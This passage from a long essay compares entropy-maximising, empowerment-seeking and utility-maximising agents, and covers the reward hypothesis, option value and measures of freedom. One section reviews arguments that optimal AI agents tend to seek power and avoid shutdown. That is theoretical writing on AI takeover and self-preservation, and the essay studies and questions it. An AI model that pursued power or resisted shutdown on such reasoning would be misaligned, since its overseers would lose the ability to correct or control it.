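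Mixing can also reverse a strict preference. The agent prefers a coin toss between an apple and a banana, which has 1 bit of entropy, to a guaranteed orange, which has 0. Now suppose it gets its choice only half the time and the toss otherwise. If it chooses the toss, it still gets an apple or a banana with equal probability, so the entropy is 1 bit. If it chooses the orange, it gets the orange with probability a half and each other fruit with probability a quarter. That has 1.5 bits of entropy, so the agent now prefers the orange.

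The expected utility of a mixture is always the average of the expected utilities of its parts. Entropy has an extra term:

$$H(pA+(1-p)B)=p\,H(A)+(1-p)\,H(B)+I$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information between which lottery is drawn and what the agent receives. It is zero only if $A$ and $B$ are the same distribution, or if one of them is certain to be drawn.

The conflict remains even if the agent keeps a utility alongside the entropy. For the softmax walker with a temperature of 1, carrying the umbrella for certain scores 5, while carrying it 73% of the time scores 5.31. The walker would rather gamble between the better act and the worse one than take the better act for certain, which no expected utility maximiser would do.

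### Rewards that depend on the policy

Tiomkin and colleagues call empowerment a "pseudo-utility function on the state space". Once it has been calculated, each state has a fixed number, which the agent averages like any other utility. An agent that values room A at 2 bits and room C at 0 values an even chance of either at 1 bit. It satisfies the independence axiom because it gets no bonus for being unsure which room it will reach.

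This utility function is specific to one world. If someone disconnected the buttons in room A, the room's empowerment would fall to zero, but a person who simply liked room A could still like it.

Intrinsic rewards, as Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues define them, depend on the agent's policy or the world's transition probabilities, but only dependence on the policy prevents a reward from being an ordinary utility:

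| Reward | Depends on transition probabilities | Depends on the policy | Ordinary reward in a fixed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten points for reaching a square | No | No | Yes |
| Empowerment of the state | Yes | No | Yes |
| Entropy of the world's response to an action | Yes | No | Yes |
| Entropy of the agent's own actions | No | Yes | No |

The third row shows the state entropy term in the maximum occupancy principle. Every action in room B has 3 bits of state entropy however the agent behaves, so a designer could enter these values in a table of rewards before the agent acts.

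No such table works for action entropy. Suppose an agent has two buttons and presses the left one with probability $p$. With fixed rewards $r_L$ and $r_R$, its average reward is

$$p\,r_L+(1-p)\,r_R$$

This is a straight line in $p$, so either always pressing one button is best or every value of $p$ is equally good. With an entropy reward, an even split is the only best policy. An agent that presses left 90% of the time gets 0.15 bits for each left press and 3.32 bits for each right press, so it has a reason to press right more often.

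Holding the rewards constant once the agent has settled on an even split doesn't help, because each press would then be worth 1 bit, and an agent that always pressed left would earn as much as one that split its presses evenly.

### Which goals a reward can capture

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that every goal can be represented as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested it in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* for Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's latest state and action. They imagined a designer, Alice, who wants a learner, Bob, to behave in certain ways and must find a reward that makes exactly those behaviours best.

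Sometimes no such reward exists. Suppose Bob passes through two states with the same two actions available in each, and Alice wants him to take a different action in each state. Two policies satisfy her. A reward that makes both policies optimal must make both actions optimal in both states, so repeating the same action is also optimal, which Alice did not want. No such reward can express "always move in the same direction" on a grid, for a similar reason.

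Abel and colleagues also drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting in small environments. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that these results are only counterexamples, and derives exact conditions for three classes of task: multi-objective tasks, risk-sensitive tasks, and modal tasks, which concern what could happen.

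Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, started from preferences between probability distributions over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. They proved that a Markov reward represents these preferences if and only if they satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and one more. The extra axiom says that putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$. The utility of a history $h$ that begins with that step is then

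$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Alice's request for different actions violates only this extra axiom, and she can fix this by including Bob's past actions in his state. A preference for entropy violates independence, and adding memory does not fix that, because a history records which buttons the agent pressed but not how likely it was to press each one. If Alice rewarded Bob for pressing whichever button he had pressed less often so far, he would alternate between left and right, so his actions would be perfectly predictable.

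Goals other than maximising entropy can also violate independence. Bowling and colleagues show that this can happen when the goal is to maximise one quantity while keeping the average of another within a limit, as engineers often do. Suppose a factory wants the highest output with average noise no higher than 50. It prefers a plan with output 5 and noise 40 to one with output 8 and noise 60, because the second breaks the limit. If it mixes each plan equally with a quiet plan that has output 1 and noise 30, both mixtures meet the limit, and the factory now prefers the one that includes the noisy plan because its output is higher. The factory's goal is reasonable, so a goal can violate independence and still be useful.

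*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) considers goals that depend on the share of time an agent spends in each state and on each action. With an ordinary reward, the goal is a sum of these shares, each multiplied by a fixed number. Pure exploration, which aims to spread the shares out, cannot be written as such a sum. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) treats pure exploration as a search over the possible shares, and notes that a policy with no memory can achieve any shares that a policy with memory can.

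Zahavy and colleagues rewrite such goals as a game between the agent and an opponent who sets the rewards. When the goal is the entropy of the shares $d(x)$, in nats, the game is

$$\max_d\;\min_r\;\Big[\sum_x d(x)\,r(x)+\ln\sum_x e^{-r(x)}\Big]$$

The opponent's best reward is $r(x)=-\ln d(x)$, which is lowest for whatever the agent does most. If an agent spends 90% of its time on one of two squares, the rewards are 0.11 for that square and 2.30 for the other. They become equal only when the agent divides its time evenly. Rewards are therefore "enough" for exploration in the sense that an agent can explore by pursuing rewards that keep changing in response to its behaviour. The same method works for the action entropy in the maximum occupancy principle.

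### Machina's mother

Critics say that people who violate independence will not stick to their plans. Machina (1989) discusses a mother with one treat and two children in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. She is indifferent about which child gets the treat but would rather toss a fair coin than choose. If the coin favours her daughter, the mother can either give her the treat or toss again. She preferred a toss to a certain result before the first toss, so it seems she should toss again, and keep doing so. If each toss cost a penny, she would lose money indefinitely and neither child would get the treat.

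This resembles a money pump, a series of trades that each look attractive but together leave a person worse off. In the simplest case, someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Starting with A, they trade it for C, trade C for B, and then pay a little to get A back. Gustafsson (2022) argues that money pumps can be used to defend every axiom of expected utility theory, including independence.

Machina replied that the argument assumes consequentialism, the view that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. According to *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990), he considered this a version of the principle that people who reject independence also reject. The mother can say that both children have had a fair chance and that a second toss would add nothing. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) adds that choices do not show a person to be irrational if they follow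 from valuing certain gambles for their own sake.

The reply works for the mother because fairness depends partly on the past. Applying it to an entropy maximiser requires specifying whether the agent maximises variety in who gets the treat or in everything that happens along the way.

### A plan the agent will keep

Suppose the only entropy the mother values is in who gets the treat. Before any toss, a plan of one toss and a plan of two both give each child an even chance, which is 1 bit of entropy. If each toss costs a penny, she plans to make just one. Once the coin has landed, the recipient is certain, so the remaining entropy is zero and she wants to toss again. She will break her plan unless she gives weight to the toss that has already happened.

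Now suppose she wants entropy in the whole path, including every toss. The chain rule for entropy says

$$H(X_1,X_2)=H(X_1)+\sum_x p(x)\,H(X_2|X_1=x)$$

Here $X_1$ is the result of the first step and $X_2$ the result of the second. Two tosses give 2 bits and one gives 1. If a bit is worth more to her than a penny, she plans the second toss from the start and still wants it after the first. Her plan is consistent, but if she can toss without limit, her children may never get the treat.

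The same is true when the agent's choices affect its later options. Suppose going left leads to four buttons and going right leads to one. Path entropy is highest when all five paths are equally likely, so the agent goes left with probability 0.8. The choice of direction has 0.72 bits of entropy, and the choice of button adds an average of 1.6 bits (2 bits with probability 0.8), for a total of 2.32 bits, or $\log_2 5$. An agent that has gone left and plans again from there will still press the four buttons with equal probability.

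Once the agent has gone left, the right branch no longer affects its best choice, because each branch adds its own entropy to the total, weighted by the probability of reaching it. The best way to continue is therefore the same whether the agent decides in advance or on arrival. The maximum occupancy principle keeps this property when it discounts later entropy, because each step of delay reduces that entropy by the same factor.

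The chain rule also reduces the conflict with independence. In the fruit example, suppose the path records whether the agent got its own choice or the fixed toss. If the agent chooses the apple-or-banana toss, this record adds 1 bit, for a total of 2. If it chooses the orange, the record adds nothing because the fruit already shows which one it got, and the total stays at 1.5. Mixing therefore no longer reverses the preference. The agent still likes gambling for its own sake, and would rather have the banana coin than be handed a banana.

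### Does every agent maximise some utility?

A defender of utility can answer that any behaviour maximises some utility function. If an agent always takes the same action in a given state, its behaviour maximises a function that assigns 1 to that action and 0 to every other. Random behaviour maximises a function that assigns every outcome the same utility, since all behaviour is then equally good.

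Both constructions always work, so they explain very little. The equal utilities fit someone who always chooses heads as well as they fit someone who tosses a coin. They don't fit a mother who would pay to toss the coin, since she could get an equally good outcome without paying.

Another possibility is to describe the outcomes in more detail. "My daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" could have more utility than "my daughter gets the treat because I chose her". This is a natural way to describe the mother's preferences, and it makes her an expected utility maximiser. An entropy maximiser would need outcomes that include the exact probability of everything that happened, such as "an apple that had a 37% chance". No outcome could then appear in two lotteries that gave it different probabilities, so the independence axiom would rule out almost nothing.

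### Measuring goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how well a utility function predicts an agent's behaviour, which gives more content to the claim that the agent maximises that function. They restrict the function to chosen variables, such as the states the agent reaches, and exclude the agent's actions. If actions were included, the function could reward whatever the agent did, and using the log-probability of its actions as utility would fit any policy exactly.

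For a single decision with $n$ actions, the score of a policy $\pi$ for a utility function $U$ is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\ln\pi_\beta(a|s)-\ln\tfrac1n\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ is the softmax policy for $U$, and $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. The score is how much better this policy predicts the agent's actions than a uniform guess does. With several decisions, $\pi_\beta$ also takes later decisions into account, and the score is summed over all of them. The softmax form comes from Jaynes's principle, so the entropy describes the observer's uncertainty and need not be something the agent wants.

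In one example, a mouse can smell whether cheese is to its left or right, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best prediction has $\beta=\ln 2$, which gives the correct direction a probability of 0.8, matching the mouse's behaviour. The average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a uniform guess, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because its behaviour is just as predictable. A mouse that moves at random scores zero for every utility function.

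A maximum occupancy agent has a goal according to the measure. Suppose the agent makes two presses, choosing among four buttons each time, and one button is fatal on the first press only. Without discounting, its first press is the fatal button with probability 1/13 and each safe button with probability 4/13. An observer would predict exactly these choices from a utility of −1 for being dead at the second press and $\beta=\ln 4$, if a dead agent counts as pressing buttons at random to no effect. The agent scores 0.10 nats for survival. An agent that chose evenly among the three safe buttons on the first press and among all four on the second would score 0.29 nats.

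The agent can behave the same way as a survival-seeker that acts with some randomness, even though its objective doesn't reward survival. This is a substantive claim because it would be false of an agent that pressed all four buttons equally often.

MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure on an agent that had to reach a goal on a four-by-ten grid without falling off a cliff. As they made the agent's actions more random, its score fell towards zero, both for the true reward and for the best utility function over states that they could find with a neural network.

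They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the true reward fell, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming for it. The neural network's score stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its route well.

An agent with a low score may still have a goal, because the observer may have left out the variable the agent cares about. The score also cannot distinguish an agent that wants to be random from one that is indifferent. A mother who insists on a fair toss to decide who gets the treat and one who doesn't care who gets it could both score zero for every utility function over recipients. Charging for the toss would distinguish them, because only the mother who values it would pay.

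## Why options are worth having

Decision theory has its own explanation of why agents keep their options open. A traveller pays extra for a refundable ticket because she doesn't yet know whether she will want to make the trip. The option to cancel is valuable because she may turn out to prefer not to go. If every case is like this one, agents that seek options are maximising utility under uncertainty, and empowerment is at best a rough measure of how useful their position is.

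### Preferences over menus

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and one item from it later. Someone who knows what they will want should value a menu only as much as its best item. A diner who prefers fish to chicken would then be indifferent between a restaurant that serves only fish and one that serves both. Many diners would prefer the restaurant that serves both, in case they feel like chicken that night.

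Kreps put three conditions on preferences between menus, assuming a finite number of items:

- The person can rank all the menus consistently.
- A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains.
- If adding chicken to a menu of fish is no improvement, then adding chicken to a menu of fish and steak is no improvement either. The same goes for any other items.

A person meets these conditions exactly when some set of possible future tastes $s$ reproduces their ranking through the formula

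$$V(M)=\sum_s p(s)\,\max_{x\in M}u(x,s)$$

Here $p(s)$ is the probability of having taste $s$, and $u(x,s)$ is the utility of item $x$ to someone with that taste. The person acts as if they will learn their taste and then pick the best item on the menu $M$.

The theorem shows only that the person chooses as if uncertain, not that they really are. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, points out that standard models of this kind cannot separate beliefs from tastes. For example, an item worth 10 with probability 1/4 adds as much to the formula as one worth 5 with probability 1/2. Gorno and Natenzon, in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, show that anyone who never prefers a smaller menu can also be modelled as extremely pessimistic about their future tastes.

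An agent that seeks empowerment can also meet Kreps's conditions. If it can bring about every item on a menu for certain, it ranks menus by how many items they have. Kreps's formula gives the same ranking for a person who will want only one item and is equally likely to want any of them. So an observer who sees only choices between such menus cannot tell whether the agent values options for their own sake or is unsure what it will want.

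### What it is worth to wait

Keeping options open is valuable when an agent will learn its preferences before it has to choose. Suppose four outcomes are available, and one of them, equally likely to be any, will be worth 10 to the agent and the others nothing. An agent that commits now gets 10 × 1/4 = 2.5 on average. If it can wait until it knows which outcome is the good one, it gets 10. The difference, 7.5, is the option value, and the agent should give up at most that much to keep all four outcomes available.

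| What the agent knows | Value of keeping the menu | Value of committing now | Option value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet, but it will learn the answer | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Nothing yet, but it will get a hint that is right 70% of the time | 7 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Nothing, and it will learn nothing | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| The answer already | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The menu has an empowerment of 2 bits in every row. An agent that values options for their own sake, at one unit of utility per bit, would therefore give up as much as 2 units of utility to keep the menu, even in the last two rows, where keeping it cannot improve the outcome.

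Option value also limits how long an agent should wait. Suppose the agent pays a daily fee to wait and has an even chance of learning the answer each day, at which point it takes the good outcome and stops paying. It will wait two days on average, so waiting is worthwhile at a fee of up to 3.75 a day.

### Power as average optimal value

Kreps started from one person's uncertainty about their own tastes. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, considered an observer who doesn't know an agent's goal. They wanted to test the claim, common in discussions of artificial intelligence, that capable agents with very different goals would all seek power. They define the power of a state as the average, over many reward functions, of how well an agent could do from there:

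$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

$V_R^*(s,\gamma)$ is the highest discounted total reward an agent could expect from state $s$ if its reward function were $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for already being in $s$, because the agent cannot control it. The fraction in front turns the discounted total into an average per step, which keeps the result finite when the agent looks far ahead.

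Suppose each end state in the three rooms has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the agent collects that reward at every step after it arrives. In room A it can pick the best of four rewards, which averages 0.8. In room B it gets the average of eight rewards whatever it does, and in room C it gets the only one, so both have a power of 0.5. Power therefore ranks the rooms as empowerment does, but unlike empowerment, it depends on which goals the observer thinks likely. If every likely goal favoured room C, C would have the most power.

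Turner and colleagues also wanted a result that did not depend on the observer's guess about goals. They take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. An action tends to be optimal, in their sense, if it is optimal for at least as many of these rearrangements as its rival is. They prove that this is so when two conditions hold:

- The paths open after the action include a copy of the paths open after its rival, once some pairs of states swap names.
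- The agent can reach the states on either side only by taking the corresponding action.

Rooms A and C show how the proof works. If an arrangement of rewards makes room C the best choice, swapping the reward of C's end state with that of one of A's end states makes room A the best choice. Different arrangements remain different after the swap, so at least as many arrangements favour A as favour C.

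The theorem does not cover room B, because B's random results are not a copy of anything in A. Suppose one of the thirteen end states is worth 10 and the rest nothing. Room A is the best room in four of the thirteen cases, and C in one. B is the best in the other eight, even though the agent has only a one in eight chance of reaching the good state there. Averaged over all thirteen cases, A is worth 3.1 and B only 0.77, so A has more power even though B is better for most of these goals. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and say that in some environments seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

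Another theorem shows that agents maximising their average reward over an unlimited future tend not to end up in any particular resting state when others are available. In the video game *Pac-Man*, a player that dies is stuck on a single "game over" screen, while one that stays alive can still reach thousands of other situations. An agent therefore does better by staying alive under most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's score.

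These results support the instrumental account of options, because every agent in the count has a goal and keeps options open only until it can use one to reach that goal.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions how much we can predict by counting states in this way. He replaces the single "shut down" state in one of Turner and colleagues' examples with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, their theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Thorstad expects that a sophisticated agent would see the states in Dreamland as much the same and value them similarly. If so, we can infer little from the number of states on either side.

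He also objects that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on rearrangements of them. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They accept that designers try to specify good reward functions, but warn that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

### Gallow's critique

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes the claim that more power, money or options would help an agent from the claim that the agent has good reason to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Gallow adds that having more options can itself be a burden, since choosing takes longer and other people may become envious.

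Gallow imagines an agent called Sia whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires, and asks what she would probably do. In one example, a different prize is available each day, and Sia can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With five prizes, the first has a one in five chance of being her favourite, so she waits on the first day with probability 0.8. Gallow therefore agrees that an agent with random desires tends to favour choices that allow more choices later.

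He denies that this amounts to a preference for survival or power. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Far more plans begin with playing than with the safe option, so if Sia picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, she will probably play. This example assumes she is as likely to want death as any other outcome. That is a fair reading of "random desires", but it makes the result a poor guide to creatures that evolved to survive.

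Gallow also finds that agents with random desires tend to prefer acts with more predictable results, at least if the strengths of those desires are normally distributed. Room B's expected utility is an average over eight results, so it is usually middling, and an agent would seldom find room B the best. On this point the instrumental account agrees with empowerment and not with path entropy.

Gallow's most general result is that, given any two complete plans, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. A commenter on his draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, answered that comparing plans in pairs is the wrong test. Sia is equally likely to prefer the first prize or the second, yet four times in five her best plan begins with waiting. The commenter expected plans that begin by acquiring technology or resources to have a similar advantage. In reply to an earlier version of this objection, Gallow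 had said that such plans may be more numerous but are also less predictable, and that he did not know which effect would be larger.

The commenter then proposed a case designed to remove both effects. An agent can make small changes to the world, or first improve its technology and then make changes ten times as large. The number of available actions stays the same, and every result is certain. The value of the technology then depends on how the agent's desires are related. An agent that values each possible history independently of the others has no reason to prefer large changes to small ones, but one that wants to maximise or minimise some quantity benefits from larger changes. Real goals usually have some structure of this kind. Someone who wants a warm house, for example, generally also prefers a slightly cool one to a freezing one. So Gallow's assumption of independent desires probably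 makes resources look less useful than they are.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the idea that power helps with most goals. He drops Turner and colleagues' assumption that agents add up rewards over time, and allows any utility function over final outcomes. He concludes that the idea may still predict little, because an observer who doesn't know an agent's goals cannot always say which of its options gives it more power. The idea predicts more when the agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

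### Hoarding

An agent that cares only about preserving its options has no reason to use them, because using one usually means losing the others. Gallow's five prizes, a to e, make a good test. Suppose the agent prefers prize b:

| Agent | First day | Prize it ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises utility | Waits | b |
| Maximises empowerment | Waits | d or e |
| Maximises the entropy of its own actions, without discounting | Waits with probability 0.8 | Each equally likely |

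The agent that maximises empowerment keeps waiting while at least two prizes are still to come. After that it has nothing left to preserve and takes whatever remains. The utility maximiser also waits at first, but stops when b arrives.

An agent that seeks empowerment waits outside the three rooms if it can, and would still wait if room C's utility were raised from 10 to a million. But an agent that waits only to find out what it wants would enter C as soon as it learned that C's utility was 10.

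Giving empowerment a small weight alongside utility doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the agent receives $w$ units of utility per bit of empowerment at every step. Outside the rooms it has 2.58 bits, so with a discount factor of 0.9 waiting for ever is worth $25.8w$. Entering C gives it 10 units once, so it waits for ever if $w$ is above about 0.39. A more patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.99, waits for ever if $w$ is above about 0.039.

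Uncertainty about future tastes does not lead to hoarding in this way. Krishna and Sadowski's *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* extends Kreps's model to repeated choices, such as how much to save and spend. Someone unsure how much they will want to spend next month has a reason to save some money now, and a reason to spend it next month if they want something badly enough.

Cannell, a strong supporter of empowerment, argues in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that much of what people want, including wealth, knowledge, status and even fun, comes from seeking empowerment. But he accepts that it cannot be their only value, because organisms that valued nothing else would never mate. He also accepts that empowerment stands in for only the long-term part of utility. An agent that maximised only empowerment would never spend $100 on a good meal, because it could do more with the money later.

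This is a larger concession than it may appear. Empowerment gives the meal no value, so something else must determine when the meal is worth more than the options that the money would buy. Dividing utility into short-term and long-term parts also requires choosing a boundary between them. The long-term proxy may still be very useful to an agent that cannot calculate what it will want in ten years, but the agent needs a utility function to decide when to stop saving.

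Supporters of the maximum occupancy principle answer instead that acting is itself the goal. Their agent gains nothing from options it never uses. In the prize game it sometimes takes a prize on the first day, and it does not wait outside the three rooms for ever if waiting offers no further choices. The agent therefore can't be accused of hoarding options, but it still takes its favourite prize only one time in five and enters room C only one time in nine.

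A defender could say that the agent has lost nothing, because on this theory it never wanted the 10 for its own sake. That reply is consistent and may be true of some animals, but it does not help someone who does want what is in room C, or give them a reason to want it less.

### Choice for its own sake

Some philosophers and economists think that choice is valuable even to a person who knows what they want. Amartya Sen compared someone who fasts with someone who starves. Both go without food, but the person who fasts could have eaten. Taking away that food would leave them worse off, even though they were never going to eat it. A model that values a set of options only by the best one cannot account for this loss.

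Sen's example of fasting is persuasive, but it gives little support to maximising the number of options. He argued that it would be odd to credit a person with as much freedom when their three options are bad, awful and gruesome as when all three are good, so counting options leaves out the important matter of how good they are. The example also depends on the person making a choice, because someone who fasts has decided not to eat when they could have, whereas the agent outside the three rooms never decides on anything.

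Ian Carter's *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) defends the idea that freedom has value apart from the value of the particular things a person is free to do. He argues partly that people are fallible and cannot know in advance which freedoms will prove useful. That makes freedom in general worth protecting, but for the same reason that the traveller buys a refundable ticket. Carter also considers whether freedom could be valuable in itself, or as part of something else that matters, such as being responsible for one's own life.

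If choice has value in itself, an agent that has learned its taste could still reasonably give up some utility to keep a menu, so that it chooses an outcome instead of merely receiving it. But something has to determine how much utility it should give up. Suppose a person thinks that making a real choice among four options is worth 2, on the scale that gives room C's result 10. They should still enter room C, but they should enter room A if C's result were worth only 1. The person has weighed choice against other goods, so choice is now part of their utility function.

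## How states, actions and time horizons are chosen

To count options, someone first has to decide what counts as one option. Measuring entropy requires similar decisions about how to divide the world into states, how to divide behaviour into actions, and how far to look ahead. These decisions are the basis of an argument against any principle that is supposed to replace goals:

1. Supporters claim that the principle can guide an agent without a goal.
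2. The behaviour it recommends depends on the description of the agent's states, actions and horizon.
3. Nothing in the principle determines which description to use.
4. So whatever does determine the description helps to decide what the agent pursues, as a goal would.

Supporters of active inference can reject premise 1 of this argument, because their agents have preferences from the start. Klyubin and colleagues would reject premise 3, because they define empowerment by the agent's own sensors and actuators (the parts it acts with). Wissner-Gross and Freer could also reject premise 3, by appealing to the positions and momenta that physics uses. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues could accept all three premises but deny that the conclusion follows. They say that death limits what an agent can do without giving it a goal, and they could say the same of a description.

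### Splitting a state

Suppose room C contains a screen that the original model left out. When the agent arrives, the screen shows a random one of 1,024 patterns of static. A more detailed model would replace C's single end state with 1,024 equally likely ones, which have 10 bits of entropy. The agent likes all the patterns equally and still has only one button.

An agent that maximises causal path entropy used to enter room B for its 3 bits, but now enters room C. The occupancy agent with equal weights on actions and states also now prefers C, by 10 bits to 5. Splitting an end state into $k$ equally likely versions adds $\ln k$ nats whenever the agent reaches it, exactly as a utility of $\ln k$ would at a temperature of 1. A designer could imitate any list of utilities as closely as they liked by choosing how finely to divide each state.

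This change does not raise empowerment, because the agent cannot control the static. Added detail raises empowerment only if the agent's actions affect it. If the model also distinguished 1,024 ways of pressing the button, and each left its own visible mark, room C would have 10 bits of empowerment, compared with 2 bits for room A.

Jaynes's rule for beliefs has the same problem. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 metre, and we want the probability that the next cube has a side of half a metre or less. Spreading probability evenly over the possible lengths gives 1/2. But a half-metre cube has a volume of 1/8 of a cubic metre, so spreading probability evenly over the possible volumes gives 1/8.

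In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes dealt with this by measuring entropy relative to a reference measure $m$, which specifies what counts as evenly spread:

$$H_m(p)=-\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{m_i}=H(p)+\sum_i p_i\ln m_i$$

He looked for $m$ in the symmetries of a problem. For example, two people with the same information should reach the same probabilities even if one measures in feet and the other in metres.

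A reference measure can also undo the effect of splitting room C's end state. If the thirteen original end states have equal weight, and the 1,024 patterns share the weight of the single state they replace, room C scores −3.70 bits both before and after the split. Room B scores −0.70, so the agent prefers B again. But if all 1,036 states in the detailed model have equal weight, C scores −0.02 and B scores −7.02.

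The choice of reference measure therefore decides which room the agent enters. The right-hand side of the formula is entropy plus an average of $\ln m$, so $\ln m$ acts as a utility function. Jaynes could defend his choice of $m$ as a fair expression of ignorance, but ignorance is not a reason for an agent to try to reach the states with the most weight.

### A hundred identical buttons

Now suppose that room C has its original end state but a hundred buttons, all of which lead there. Pressing them equally often produces $\log_2 100$, or 6.64 bits, of action entropy. The table shows how each change affects room C's score:

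| Quantity | Better of A and B | C originally | C with 1,024 random patterns | C with 100 identical buttons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Causal path entropy, end states only | 3 bits | 0 | 10 bits | 0 |
| Maximum occupancy, equal weights | 5 bits | 0 | 10 bits | 6.64 bits |
| Maximum occupancy, actions only | 2 bits | 0 | 0 | 6.64 bits |
| Empowerment | 2 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |

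An occupancy agent that values only its own actions takes each of the 108 combinations of room and button equally often, so it enters room C 93% of the time, up from one time in nine. Empowerment stays at zero. Klyubin and colleagues introduce empowerment with a very similar case, in which an agent has a hundred actions but always perceives the same result, and so has no control. Empowerment in effect merges all action sequences that lead to the same results.

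A supporter of maximum occupancy could answer that pressing a hundred buttons takes a hundred different movements, and that varied movement is what the agent wants. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't settle how finely to divide movements. Even dividing every action in the same way can change what the agent prefers. With a discount factor of 0.9, the occupancy agent preferred nine actions for ten steps followed by death to four actions for ever, by 14.3 nats to 13.9. If the model distinguishes doing each action with the left hand from doing it with the right, the nine actions become eighteen and the four become eight. The agent then prefers the endless life, by 20.8 nats to 18.8.

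As with softmax choice, measuring entropy relative to a default policy stops duplicate buttons from making a room more attractive, because the default probabilities add up to 1 in every room, however many buttons it has. It does the same for room A's four distinct results, which is why Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call such a default "self-defeating" for their purposes. A designer could give each duplicate button a hundredth of the weight of a button in room A, but would first have to decide which buttons were duplicates. The agent could instead merge actions whose results have the same probabilities. Room B's four buttons would then count as one, and the agent would rank the three rooms in the same order as empowerment does.

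### Counting options as a measure of freedom

Economists met a similar problem when they tried to measure freedom. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, compared menus by how much freedom of choice they offer. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, sets out their three axioms, which apply to menus drawn from a finite list:

- All menus with only one item offer the same freedom.
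- A menu of two different items offers more freedom than either item alone.
- Adding the same new item to two menus does not change how they compare.

The only transitive ranking that satisfies all three axioms ranks menus by the number of items on them. By the first axiom, a traveller who can only take seat 14B on a flight to Rome is as free as one who can only fly to Tokyo. If both are also offered seat 14A on the Rome flight, they remain equally free by the third axiom, even though one is choosing between neighbouring seats and the other between continents. Swapping items one at a time shows that all menus of the same size offer equal freedom. By the second and third axioms, every extra item then adds freedom.

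Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting a "naive principle", and Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, describes its "profound arbitrariness". The objection also applies to empowerment, which ranks menus by the number of results they offer when the agent can reliably bring about each result and tell them all apart. Empowerment then assigns 1 bit both to a choice between two seats and to a choice between Rome and Tokyo.

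In 2000 Pattanaik and Xu proposed counting groups of similar options instead. Ryan explains that the method sorts a menu into the fewest groups in which all the options are similar to one another. The two seats would then count as one option. But someone has to decide which options are similar, and the method doesn't allow for degrees of similarity. Rome and Milan must therefore either count as one destination or be treated as being as different as Rome and Tokyo.

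Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, took the range of options into account by treating them as points in space. Someone who can work either 20 or 40 hours a week gains no range from being allowed to work 30. This method depends on someone choosing which features of the options to measure.

Sen answered that freedom depends on how valuable the options are. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, describes a problem with using people's own preferences to measure that value. Bob would rather be a doctor than a farmer, until the government closes the medical schools and he comes to prefer farming. If we judge his freedom by whether he can do what he now likes best, he has lost no freedom. Some theorists instead use the preferences that Bob could reasonably have, but they disagree about what is reasonable. Costella argues that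 Bob's actual preferences are enough if we also ask which options let him express what he cares about, since he can do this by rejecting an option as well as by choosing one.

Foster notes that counting options can also follow from uncertainty about preferences, if every ranking of the options is equally likely to be the agent's. But the probabilities this assumption gives depend on how the options are listed. If the list contains one flight to Rome and one to Tokyo, the traveller's favourite is Rome with probability 1/2. Listing two seats on the Rome flight separately raises this to 2/3, although the traveller has not changed.

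### Looking too near or too far

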